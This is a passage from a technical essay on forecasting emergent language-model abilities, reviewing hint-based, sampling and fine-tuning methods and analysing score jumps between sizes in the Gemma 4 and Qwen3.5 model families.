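This line rises smoothly from 0 to 100% for a model with no ability. It's useless for forecasting, because every model that starts at zero gets the same line. The researchers prove more generally that hints can't improve the best possible forecast if a model's hinted score depends only on H and its unhinted score. Hints can help only if models with the same unhinted score get different hinted scores.

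Masking and truncation separate models that score near zero, but partly by measuring a different skill. Suppose a problem requires one idea that only models above a certain size can find. A hint that includes the idea leaves only routine algebra, which models get better at gradually with scale. The hinted scores would rise smoothly at every size and would not predict the jump in unhinted scores. This objection applies especially to truncation, which barely helps until the prompt contains most of the solution, so its informative scores come mainly from the last few steps.

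The forecast also assumes that scale helps equally at every hint level. In the invented example, each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds. If it added 3 to the log-odds without hints, the 10²¹ model could still have an unhinted score of 0.7%, but the 10²³ model would score 73% instead of 27%. On the real Delphi data, the assumption fits worst near the floor, where the forecast depends on it most.

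The accurate Delphi forecasts are some evidence that hinted and unhinted scores on grade-school mathematics follow a common trend. They don't show whether the trend has a threshold, because the formula contains a floor and an emergence point. Testing for a threshold requires measuring what small models can do without help.

### Sampling until a model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used a method called PassUntil, in which a model attempts a problem until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, its estimated chance of success is r/K. They usually set r to 1 or 2 and capped attempts at 10,000 or 100,000.

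They trained seven models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the six smallest to forecast the largest model's scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems graded by running the model's code, they forecast 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%, the best of four results. On a task of naming films from emojis, they forecast 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%, an error of nearly a fifth.

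The extrapolation was also short. The largest model had 1.6 times the parameters and about 2.5 times the training compute of the next largest, while the Delphi forecast covered a thousandfold increase.

Hu and colleagues got these results by fitting each problem separately. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5B model. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5B model succeeded 0.8% of the time. An average over both would mostly reflect the easy problem. For problems with too few successes to fit, they estimated the chance of success from the model's loss on a correct solution.

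The method takes a lot of compute because weaker models need more attempts. A model with a 0.001% chance of solving a problem needs 100,000 attempts, on average, to solve it once. Stopping at the first success also biases the estimate upwards. If the true chance is 0.1%, the average value of 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, is about 0.7%, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. Requiring more successes reduces the bias but takes more attempts.

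Luck causes other problems. Someone guessing at random would have a 63% chance of answering a given AIME problem correctly at least once in 1,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because models often produced those words by accident. They also excluded multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides any small improvement.

### Rises that speed up

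These measurements bear on the dispute about thresholds because they keep the original pass-or-fail scoring. Hu and colleagues found that small models which appear to score zero often have a tiny chance of success, and that it grows with size. On several tasks it followed this formula, where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants:

Chance of success = e^(−c × N^(−α))

This is the same kind of curve that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived from a smoothly falling loss. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

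log(−log(chance)) = log c − α log N

On five of eight tasks about unusual patterns, such as rewriting dates in an invented format, the line bent because performance improved faster with model size than the formula predicts. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the curves for those tasks were harder to judge.

A chain of steps can't explain this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The logarithms of the steps' chances of success add up, so the steps that improve quickly soon stop limiting the model. Overall improvement then slows to the rate of the slowest step. Hu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the steps improve at different rates.

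Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a network may contain two mechanisms for solving the task. A slowly improving one works better in small models, and a quickly improving one overtakes it as models grow. The combined curve would then steepen without a break. A formula with two mechanisms fit the results better, but it has more constants to adjust, and the tests had only 20 questions per task. They describe their check of this idea as superficial.

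### Allowing a fixed number of attempts

Sampling a fixed number of times makes the cost easier to control. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for Pythia models on GSM8K, with k up to 10,000. As k grew, the scaling curves became steeper and lost their apparent ceiling.

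More attempts didn't make long-range forecasts easier, though. With 1 or 100 attempts per problem, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model used in the fit had at least about 1% of the target model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, it had to have about 3%. Sampling also took so much compute that the researchers used only 128 problems from each test.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* treats extra attempts as another kind of hint, setting H to log₂ k for k attempts, so each doubling of k raises H by 1. Forecasts made this way were generally better than the baseline but worse than the average of masking and truncation. One possible reason is that the hint formula has no term for the interaction between k and training compute. Krajewski and colleagues needed such a term when they fitted pass@k on HumanEval, because extra attempts brought faster gains in models trained with more compute.

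### Fine-tuning small models on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the models instead of changing the test. They found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models start to succeed at it, and that more training examples lower this threshold further. They measured how the threshold moves with the number of examples to estimate where it would be with almost no fine-tuning.

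They describe each curve with a flat line that turns upwards at a loss of E:

Score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score on the flat part and A is the slope after the turn. With D fine-tuning examples, E follows

E = c + k × (log D)^α

where c, k and α are constants. They fitted everything together, then set D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The value of E at that point is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

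Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of a 3B OpenLLaMA model to forecast the loss at which models in the series would start scoring above chance on four tests, then checked the forecasts with 7B and 13B models. The forecasts were within 0.1 nats on every test. They could make them from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar.

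By the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, cutting a loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats takes nearly three times as much compute. The permitted error of 0.1 nats is therefore about as large as the method's two- to fourfold lead in compute, although many of the actual errors were smaller.

In a harder case, Llama 2 models solved almost none of the programming problems in a test called APPS, and even the 70B model scored only 0.16%. Fine-tuning results suggested that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to score clearly above zero, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody could check the forecast.

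The method needs a suitable training set and a separate fine-tuning run for every combination of checkpoint and amount of data. It forecasts the point where improvement begins, while hints can be used to forecast the score itself. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the formation of a new one. If the ability is new, success after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what the original model could do.

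### Ranking models that are all near zero

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of several weak models is better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* ranks such models without sampling any answers. It runs each model over an expert's written solution and records, for every token, how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain the model was. A weighted combination of 80 such statistics was used to rank 18 reasoning models. On tests not used to set the weights, the correlation with the true ranking averaged 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the models were ranked by their loss on ordinary web text, the correlation was 0.36. Setting the weights still requires real scores on other tests.

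Hints also make low-scoring models easier to rank because they spread the scores apart. *Hinted Scaling Laws* compared seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. With truncated solutions as hints, one attempt per problem ranked the models about as well as five or six attempts without hints. On AIME, the ranking was most accurate when the hint contained 70% of the solution and much less accurate when it contained all of it, while on Humanity's Last Exam the ranking kept improving up to the full solution.

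But the true ranking of two models depends on the measure. Suppose one model always solves the same 2 of 100 problems and never solves the others, while a second has a 1% chance of solving each problem. The first has twice the average accuracy on a single attempt, but with 50 attempts per problem, it still solves 2% while the second solves about 39%.

Something similar happened on Humanity's Last Exam. Average accuracy and pass@5 ranked about 17 of the 21 pairs of models the same way, but average accuracy and pass@50 matched on only about 11, no better than chance. On AIME, the order of the models stayed the same up to 50 attempts.

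Average accuracy can also mislead when scores are this low. Qwen2.5 32B scored 2.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly below the 1.5B model's 2.6%, even though it scored 13% on AIME and the 1.5B model scored less than 1%. Differences as small as the one on Humanity's Last Exam may reflect how models guess more than what they can work out.

When choosing which model to train further, knowing whether a model ever finds a solution can be more useful than knowing how often it does. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten base models, which have had no post-training and can rarely complete a long programming task. They replayed successful attempts by frontier models up to just before the edit that made the code pass its tests, then gave each base model K tries at continuing from there.

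The resulting scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. When the replayed attempts came from that test, the rank correlation was 0.988 with 8 or 16 tries. It fell to 0.906 with 32 tries because the strongest models were approaching the maximum score and two of them tied.

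## Gemma 4: a jump between sizes and the model later released in the gap

The methods in the previous section need access to a model's probabilities, a way to alter its prompts, or thousands of attempts at each problem. Most people comparing released models have only a few finished models and one published score for each. Google's Gemma 4 family is a useful case because scores jumped between two widely separated sizes, and Google later released a model between them in size.

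Gemma 4 launched in April 2026 with three dense models, called E2B, E4B and 31B, and a mixture-of-experts model called 26B A4B. The E stands for "effective" parameters, a count that leaves out some large lookup tables. Google DeepMind's model card at launch gave AIME 2026 scores of 37.5% for E2B, 42.5% for E4B and 89.2% for 31B. The score rose 5 points from E2B to E4B, which is twice the size, and 47 points from E4B to 31B, which is nearly seven times the size. The dense models alone don't show how scores changed between those last two sizes.

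In June, Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* presented a new dense model as "bridging the gap" between E4B and 26B A4B. The card that Google DeepMind had online by July lists all five models and leaves the earlier scores unchanged:

| Model | Effective or active parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | BigBench Extra Hard | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3B | 37.5% | 43.4% | 21.9% | Not given |
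| E4B | 4.5B | 42.5% | 58.6% | 33.1% | Not given |
| 12B | 11.95B | 77.5% | 78.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| 26B A4B | 3.8B | 88.3% | 82.3% | 64.8% | 8.7% |
| 31B | 30.7B | 89.2% | 84.3% | 74.4% | 19.5% |

All five models wrote out their reasoning before answering, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The older Gemma 3 27B, which answered without this thinking mode, scored 20.8% on AIME, well below a new model with a tenth of its parameters. It therefore makes sense to compare models by size only within the new family, and even that comparison has problems.

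### Reading the line at 12B

We can plot the log-odds of the score against the logarithm of model size and draw a straight line through E4B and 31B, the dense models on either side of the gap. The line gives the score a 12B model would get if scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve.

On AIME, E4B's score of 42.5% has log-odds of ln(0.425/0.575) = −0.30, and 31B's 89.2% has log-odds of 2.11, which is 2.41 higher. Going from E4B's 4.5 billion parameters to 31B's 30.7 billion takes 2.77 doublings, and the 12B model is 1.41 doublings above E4B, or 51% of the way. The line therefore gives the 12B model log-odds of −0.30 + 0.51 × 2.41 = 0.93, or a score of 72%.

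| Test | Line at 12B | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 71.6% | 77.5% | +5.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.6% | 78.8% | +5.2 points |
| BigBench Extra Hard | 54.9% | 53.0% | −1.9 points |

(Allowing for the 25% that guessing earns on GPQA Diamond changes its figure only slightly, to 73.0%.)

AIME scores rose both from E4B to 12B and from 12B to 31B, so the rise in the launch scores did not all happen at a single size in the gap. If it had, the 12B model would have scored about 42%, like E4B, or about 89%, like 31B, but it scored between the two.

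This is a fairly weak test of smoothness, though. Any rising curve must pass between 42.5% and 89.2%, and many curves with a sudden step would pass near 72%. Nobody published the line before the 12B model came out. Google also chose which models to release, and it might not have released a 12B model that scored badly.

Most of the jump remains in the smaller gap between E4B and 12B, where the AIME score rises by 35 points, three quarters of the original rise. A smooth curve and a threshold at 8B would both fit those two scores. A model of about 7.3B, halfway between E4B and 12B on a logarithmic axis, would help to distinguish them, but Google hasn't released a Gemma 4 model of that size. On a straight line between the two scores, that model would score 61%, whereas with a threshold at 8B it would score close to E4B's 42.5%.

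### Gains per doubling

The dense models are unevenly spaced in size, so the table gives the gain from each model to the next per doubling of effective parameters. Gains are in percentage points, with log-odds in brackets.

| Step | Doublings | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | BigBench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B to E4B | 0.97 | 5 (0.22) | 16 (0.63) | 12 (0.59) |
| E4B to 12B | 1.41 | 25 (1.09) | 14 (0.69) | 14 (0.58) |
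| 12B to 31B | 1.36 | 9 (0.64) | 4 (0.27) | 16 (0.70) |

BigBench Extra Hard scores rise much more steadily than those on AIME, the other reasoning test. Their successive gains of 12, 14 and 16 points have almost the same slope in log-odds, as they would on the rising part of a single S-curve. The gains on AIME are 5, 25 and 9 points.

The 25-point gain is unremarkable in itself, since its slope of 1.09 is close to the 1.0 of the invented sigmoid in the first section, which has no threshold. The step before it is odder, because doubling the model's size raised the AIME score by only five points. Five points is one and a half problems on a 30-problem exam, though, so sampling error could explain much of why that gain was so small.

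An outside measurement suggests that Google's score for E4B may be low. Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME 26*, a page that collects published results, lists 50.3% for E4B instead of 42.5%. Replacing Google's figure with this one changes the three log-odds slopes from 0.22, 1.09 and 0.64 to 0.54, 0.87 and 0.64, and shrinks the step from E4B to 12B from 35 points to 27. Mixing scores from different testers isn't good practice, because their prompts and token limits may differ, but it shows how much the shape of a four-model curve can depend on one score.

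BigBench Extra Hard is more likely than AIME to produce a smooth curve, however the models' underlying abilities change. It has far more questions, and its score pools 23 kinds of task. If performance on each kind jumped at a different model size, the pooled score could still climb steadily. AIME covers one kind of task, so a sudden change in the ability it tests is less likely to be averaged out.

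### What the two smallest models would have predicted

Wei's argument about emergence was mainly that small models give no warning of what larger ones will do. Gemma 4 allows a rough check. We can draw the log-odds line through E2B and E4B alone and extend it upwards:

| Test | Forecast for 12B | Actual | Forecast for 31B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 50.0% | 77.5% | 57.3% | 89.2% |
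| GPQA Diamond | 77.5% | 78.8% | 89.1% | 84.3% |
| BigBench Extra Hard | 53.1% | 53.0% | 71.5% | 74.4% |

On BigBench Extra Hard, a line through the scores of two small models forecasts the 12B score almost exactly and comes within 3 points of the score of a model nearly seven times larger than E4B. A line based on only two models shouldn't be this accurate, and some of the accuracy is probably luck. The GPQA forecasts are also good, but allowing for guessing changes them to 82% and 94%, which are less accurate. On AIME, the forecasts are 27 and 32 points too low.

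The small Gemma 4 models' scores predicted larger models' scores well on one reasoning test but barely at all on AIME. Both small models scored well above the floor on AIME, so this failure differs from the one with Delphi, whose small models scored too close to zero to show a trend.

### Jumps on other tests

Scores on IFBench and the telecom part of Tau2 also rise unusually far between E4B and 12B, as they do on AIME. On IFBench, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, the four dense models score 38%, 44%, 74% and 76% in order of size. The line from E4B to 31B gives 61% at 12B, 13 points below the 12B model's actual score. On the telecom part of Tau2, where models handle customer-service cases with tools, the scores are 19.7%, 18.4%, 54.4% and 69.3%, and the 12B model's score is 12 points above the line.

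These tests have little in common with competition mathematics, so a threshold specific to mathematical reasoning seems a less likely explanation. Something more general may have changed between E4B and 12B, such as the design or the training. But on some tests the 12B model scores slightly below the line. It scores 77.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the line gives 78.5%. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of command-line tasks, it scores 18.0% and the line gives 18.4%.

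On GraphWalks, the largest jump is between the two smallest models, where AIME scores barely change. The test puts a long description of a graph in the prompt and asks the model to trace links through it. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives scores without thinking mode of 4.1 for E2B, 50.9 for E4B, 71.0 for 12B and 82.3 for 31B. The score is F1, which gives partial credit for a partly correct set of answers, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause of the jump.

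It's still hard to know what E2B is missing. It might lose track of the links, or it might fail to give its answer in the expected form. A general inability to use long prompts doesn't explain its score of 4.1, because E2B scores 70.4% at 128,000 tokens on RULER, another long-context test, compared with 86.6% for E4B.

### Humanity's Last Exam and independent scores

Google gives Humanity's Last Exam scores only for the three larger models. Between the dense 12B and 31B models, the score rises from 5.2% to 19.5%, about 10 points per doubling. In log-odds, that is 1.09 units per doubling, as steep as the rise in AIME scores between E4B and 12B. Extending this log-odds trend down to E4B would give a score of about 1%, below what a model might get by guessing, so the missing scores might not have shown much.

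Independent results are different. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) reports the 31B model's scores, and Design for Online's *Gemma 4 12B (Reasoning)* (2026) republishes Artificial Analysis' results for the 12B model. Design for Online has similar pages for E2B, E4B and 26B A4B.

| Test and source | E2B | E4B | 12B | 26B A4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Google DeepMind | Not given | Not given | 5.2% | 8.7% | 19.5% |
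| Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis | 4.8% | 3.7% | 14.8% | 18.3% | 23% |
| GPQA Diamond, Google DeepMind | 43.4% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis | 43.3% | 57.6% | 75.3% | 79.2% | 86% |

Google's reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam nearly quadruple between 12B and 31B. The independent scores rise by only about half between those sizes, but quadruple between E4B and 12B. The location of any threshold therefore depends on which set of scores is used. The two testers may have used different settings or different questions, since the full exam includes some questions with images.

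On GPQA Diamond the testers agree much more closely, and the independent scores are slightly closer to a smooth curve. A straight line between the independent scores for E4B and 31B gives 74.5% at 12B, and the 12B model scored 75.3%.

Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an overall index, on which the four dense models scored 15.2, 18.8, 29.2 and 39. The score rose by about 4 points per doubling on the first step and about 7 on each of the next two. The overall index therefore rises faster after E4B, but it doesn't spike between E4B and 12B.

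### Effective and total parameters

All these calculations use effective parameters for E2B and E4B. If all parameters are counted, E2B has 5.1B and E4B has 8B, so both are much closer to 12B.

The difference comes mainly from per-layer embeddings. An ordinary language model has one table that turns each token into a list of numbers. E2B and E4B also have a small table for each layer. In E2B, these extra tables hold 2.34 billion parameters across 35 layers, or about 255 per layer for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary. For each token it processes, the model looks up only that token's rows, about 9,000 parameters in total, so the tables take up memory but add very little computation.

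The effective parameter count is therefore better for estimating training compute, because applying the 6ND rule to total parameters would overcount the compute used by these tables. Total parameters may matter more for how many facts a model can store.

The choice makes a large difference to the curve. On the total axis, E4B to 12B is only 0.58 doublings, so the AIME gain becomes 60 points per doubling instead of 25. Repeating the filled-gap test gives:

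| Test | Line at 12B, effective parameters | Line at 12B, total parameters | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 72% | 60% | 77.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74% | 68% | 78.8% |
| BigBench Extra Hard | 55% | 46% | 53.0% |

When size is measured by total parameters, the 12B model scores above the line on all three tests, by 17, 11 and 7 points. This makes the rise look far more like a jump, even though the models and their scores are the same.

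Even the parameter totals aren't counted consistently. The component sizes in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* add up to E2B's 5.1B total only if its image and audio encoders are included, while the 30.7B total for the largest model leaves out its 550-million-parameter image encoder. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 E4B* calls the model a mixture of experts with 4.5B of its 8B parameters active, but E4B is a dense model with lookup tables.

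### The mixture-of-experts model

The choice of axis matters even more for the 26B A4B model, which has 25.2 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active. Each layer contains 128 small networks called experts, and the model uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

The mixture-of-experts model scores 88.3% on AIME. By active parameters, it falls between E2B and E4B, and a line through those two models' scores gives 41% at its size. By total parameters, it falls between 12B and 31B, and a line through their scores gives 87%, very close to its actual score.

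Total parameters predict this model's score better on some tests than on others. On GPQA Diamond, the line from 12B to 31B predicts 83% and the model scores 82.3%, but the line predicts 70% on BigBench Extra Hard against an actual 64.8%, and 15% on Humanity's Last Exam against 8.7%. By the same line, a dense model would need 28B parameters to match its score on AIME, 21B on GPQA Diamond, about 20B on BigBench Extra Hard and 17B on Humanity's Last Exam, so no single dense size matches the model on all four tests.

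26B A4B scores more than twice as high as E4B on AIME but uses fewer parameters per token, so the jump can't be explained by E4B doing too little computation per token. Having too few layers, which Zhao and colleagues found can limit small transformers, can't explain it either, because E4B has 42 layers and 26B A4B has only 30. The jump could still come from a threshold in total parameters or a difference in training.

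### Differences in design and training

Models in a scaling ladder share the same design, but Google adapted each Gemma 4 model to the hardware it expected people to run it on, from phones to servers.

| | E2B | E4B | 12B | 26B A4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 35 | 42 | 48 | 30 | 60 |
| Per-layer embeddings | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Local attention window (tokens) | 512 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
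| Maximum context (tokens) | 128K | 128K | 256K | 256K | 256K |
| Image encoder | 150M | 150M | None | 550M | 550M |
| Audio encoder | 305M | 305M | None | None | None |
| Audio in training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Several of these differences fall between E4B and 12B, where the AIME score jumps. The two smallest models also save memory by sharing stored attention data between layers, while the larger ones save it by using the same numbers for two of the quantities that attention needs. Google's *Gemma 4 12B: The Developer Guide* says the 12B model has the same decoder structure as 31B. The step from E4B to 12B therefore changes both size and design, while the step from 12B to 31B changes little besides size and how the models take in images and sound.

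The amount of training text could matter more than any of this, and Google hasn't disclosed it. The technical report describes the pre-training as similar to Gemma 3's and gives January 2025 as the data cutoff. (AIME 2026 took place after that date, so the models can't have memorised its problems during pre-training.) Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, found no token count for any of the five models in either version of the report. The report gives the number of chips used for each model but not how long they ran, so we can't work out the training compute that way. It also doesn't describe post-training in enough detail to show whether each size was post-trained the same way, including any distillation from a larger model.

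Google did publish training token counts for Gemma 3. Kili Technology reports them as 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion, rising with model size. If Gemma 4 E4B, 12B and 31B followed the same pattern, with 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens, then by the 6ND rule training compute would have risen eightfold from E4B to 12B but only threefold from 12B to 31B.

A log-odds line drawn against this hypothetical compute predicts 78% on AIME for the 12B model, close to its actual 77.5%. AIME scores rise by 12 points per doubling of compute from E4B to 12B and by 7 from 12B to 31B, compared with 25 and 9 per doubling of parameters. On BigBench Extra Hard, the same method predicts 61% for the 12B model, 8 points above its actual score. Scores on that test rise by 7 and then 14 points per doubling of compute, compared with 14 and 16 per doubling of parameters. With these token counts, AIME scores would follow a smooth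 curve, while BigBench Extra Hard scores would rise faster from 12B to 31B than from E4B to 12B.

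## Qwen3.5: a 51-point rise between 2B and 4B parameters

Gemma 4's AIME score rose by 35 points between two dense models 1.4 doublings apart. Qwen3.5, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in February and March 2026, has a larger rise over a smaller gap. On the February 2025 HMMT mathematics contest, the 2B model scores 22.9% and the 4B model scores 74.0%.

The table shows the five dense models' thinking-mode scores from Qwen's model cards. SuperGPQA is a multiple-choice test like GPQA but covers many more subjects.

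| Model | HMMT Feb 2025 | HMMT Nov 2025 | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Not given | Not given | 11.9% | 21.3% | 42.3% |
| 2B | 22.9% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 37.5% | 66.5% |
| 4B | 74.0% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 52.9% | 79.1% |
| 9B | 83.2% | 82.9% | 81.7% | 58.2% | 82.5% |
| 27B | 92.0% | 89.8% | 85.5% | 65.6% | 86.1% |

The card for the two smallest models lists the benchmark only as "GPQA", but the scores are for the Diamond set. The card lists 40.1% for the older Qwen3-1.7B, which matches that model's GPQA Diamond score in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

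The rise on HMMT is too large to be luck. On a 30-problem contest, 51 points is about 15 problems, and the rise on the November contest is even larger, at 57 points. *First-step Evaluation Report* also independently reproduces the 4B model's scores on other tests, with 76.1% on GPQA Diamond and 79.4% on MMLU-Pro, both within half a point of Qwen's figures.

### Every test slows down after 4B

The next table shows the gain per doubling of parameters, in percentage points, with log-odds in brackets.

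| Step | Doublings | HMMT Feb 2025 | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B to 2B | 1.32 | Unknown | 30 (1.56) | 12 (0.60) | 18 (0.75) |
| 2B to 4B | 1.00 | 51 (2.26) | 25 (1.10) | 15 (0.63) | 13 (0.65) |
| 4B to 9B | 1.17 | 8 (0.47) | 5 (0.28) | 5 (0.18) | 3 (0.19) |
| 9B to 27B | 1.58 | 6 (0.53) | 2 (0.18) | 5 (0.20) | 2 (0.17) |

(The model names are rounded. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 2B* gives that model 2.3 billion parameters, for example.)

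A slope of 2.26 log-odds units per doubling is about twice the steepest slope on AIME in Gemma 4. But the slope also changes at 4B on SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, which have no obvious jump. Scores on both rise at a fairly steady rate up to 4B and then at about a third of that rate. HMMT scores rise more steeply than the others at every step, and they also slow down after 4B.

This suggests that much of the jump isn't specific to competition mathematics. If we plot the log-odds of HMMT scores against parameters, a line through the 4B and 27B models gives 63% at 2B, 40 points above the 2B model's actual score. If we plot them against each model's log-odds on SuperGPQA instead, the line gives 35%, and the gap shrinks to 12 points.

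So a 2B model this weak on general science questions should also do badly on HMMT, though not quite as badly as this one does. The larger puzzle is why the 4B model is so much better than the 2B model at nearly everything, or equivalently, why the 9B and 27B models aren't further ahead of the 4B. A threshold in mathematical reasoning wouldn't explain that, but a difference in how Qwen trained the models might.

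### How much the scoring rule explains

HMMT uses exact-match scoring, so the q^k argument from the 2022 dispute applies. If a problem takes 20 independent steps, the chance of getting each step right is the twentieth root of the score:

| Model | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT Feb 2025 score | 22.9% | 74.0% | 83.2% | 92.0% |
| Chance of getting each step right | 92.9% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
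| Chance of a mistake per step | 7.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Raising per-step reliability by less than 6 points is enough to more than triple the score, so the jump would be hard to see on a chart of per-step reliability.

The 4B model makes about a fifth as many mistakes per step as the 2B model, whereas each later doubling of size cuts mistakes by only about a third. This estimate assumes 20 steps, but assuming 5 would only change the first reduction from 4.8-fold to 4.4-fold. Exact-match scoring makes the rise look more dramatic, but reliability per step also improved far more between 2B and 4B than the later trend would suggest.

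### A score below chance

The 0.8B model scores 11.9% on GPQA Diamond, less than half the 25% expected from guessing. On 198 questions, random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in 50,000 tries. A lack of knowledge alone can't explain this result, just as it can't explain the near-0% MMLU scores of the reinitialised Qwen models. Either the model picks wrong options more often than chance, or many of its responses contain no valid answer.

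Missing answers are the more likely cause. Only 48% of the responses could have contained a valid answer if every valid answer were a blind guess, and the share would be lower if the valid answers were more accurate than guesses.

Qwen warns in its model card that in thinking mode the 0.8B model is more prone than the other Qwen3.5 models to "thinking loops", which may stop it from finishing a response and leave the grader with no answer to mark. Qwen also recommends telling models to give their answer choice in a fixed format, so some responses may have contained an answer that the grader couldn't read.

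Turning off thinking mode is a good test because the model's parameters stay the same. Artificial Analysis tested the 0.8B model both ways, and Design for Online's model directory lists the results. Without thinking, the model scores 23.6% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as guessing (*Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)*, 2026). With thinking, it scores 11.1% (*Qwen3.5 0.8B (Reasoning)*, 2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, thinking lowers its score from 4.9% to 1.2%.

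About 12 of the 40 points gained on GPQA between 0.8B and 2B are therefore there only because the smaller model does worse with thinking than without it. The remaining 28 points are still a large gain.

On MMLU-Pro, however, thinking raises the 0.8B model's score from 29.7% to 42.3%, so the model must finish often enough on those questions for the reasoning to help. If loops are more common on harder questions, they will lower a small model's scores most on the hardest tests. Scores on those tests will then stay low and flat until a larger model starts finishing its answers, when they will rise suddenly, even if reasoning ability has grown steadily. Loops may also be why the card gives no HMMT scores for the 0.8B model, though its only explanation for empty cells is "not yet available or not applicable".

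### Whether the 2B model finishes its solutions

The HMMT jump depends on the 2B model's score, and the evidence about that model's unfinished answers is indirect. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the 2B model used about 390 million output tokens on the company's set of tests, compared with about 240 million for the 4B model, 260 million for the 9B model and 98 million for the 27B model. A model that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit would use a lot of tokens, but so would one that works through every problem at length.

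Looping does seem to decline with size in another family. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts how often two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 returned to a line of reasoning they had already rejected. With random sampling, this happened in 48% of the 1.5B model's failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems and 38% of the 7B model's. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the figures were 83% and 52%. These percentages cover only failed attempts, and a model can loop for a while and still give an answer.

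A hypothetical example shows how much unfinished solutions could affect the scores. Suppose the 2B model finishes half of its HMMT attempts and gets 46% of those right, while the 4B model finishes 95% and gets 78% of those right. Their scores would be 23% and 74%, as in Qwen's results, but accuracy on finished attempts would rise by only 32 points. That comparison would still favor the 2B model, because its unfinished attempts would probably include most of the hardest problems.

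However, the 4B model has the same problem. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) found in *Mellum2 Technical Report* that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never stopped reasoning, and that larger models in the same families stopped more reliably. Without a cap on reasoning, some of the 4B models' scores were close to zero. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) traces many of Qwen3.5-4B's longest answers to repetition rather than deeper reasoning. If the 4B model's HMMT score also includes unfinished attempts, correcting both models' scores might not shrink the jump much.

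Token limits and sampling settings could also affect the comparison. Qwen recommends allowing 81,920 output tokens on competition mathematics, compared with 32,768 on most questions. Its card for the smaller models gives the sampling settings used for their scores, including a penalty for reusing words, but its card for the 4B and 9B models gives none for the text benchmarks. The 51-point rise compares scores from these two cards, so outsiders can't confirm that Qwen tested the 2B and 4B models the same way.

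Answer length can also hide differences between models. The 4B and 9B models used about two and a half times as many tokens as the 27B model. If the extra reasoning helped, their scores are closer to the 27B model's than they would be with answers of equal length. That would flatten the curve above 4B and make the rise from 2B to 4B stand out more.

### Small models trained by larger ones

In the previous generation, Qwen3, the two largest models went through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning. The smaller ones, from 0.6B to 14B, learned from larger Qwen3 models instead.

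This distillation had two phases. The small model first trained on responses that larger models had generated. It then generated its own responses, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of Qwen3-32B or the 235B flagship. This second phase gave the small model detailed feedback on its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get from copying finished solutions.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares the second phase with reinforcement learning on the same 8B model. Both versions start from the end of the first phase:

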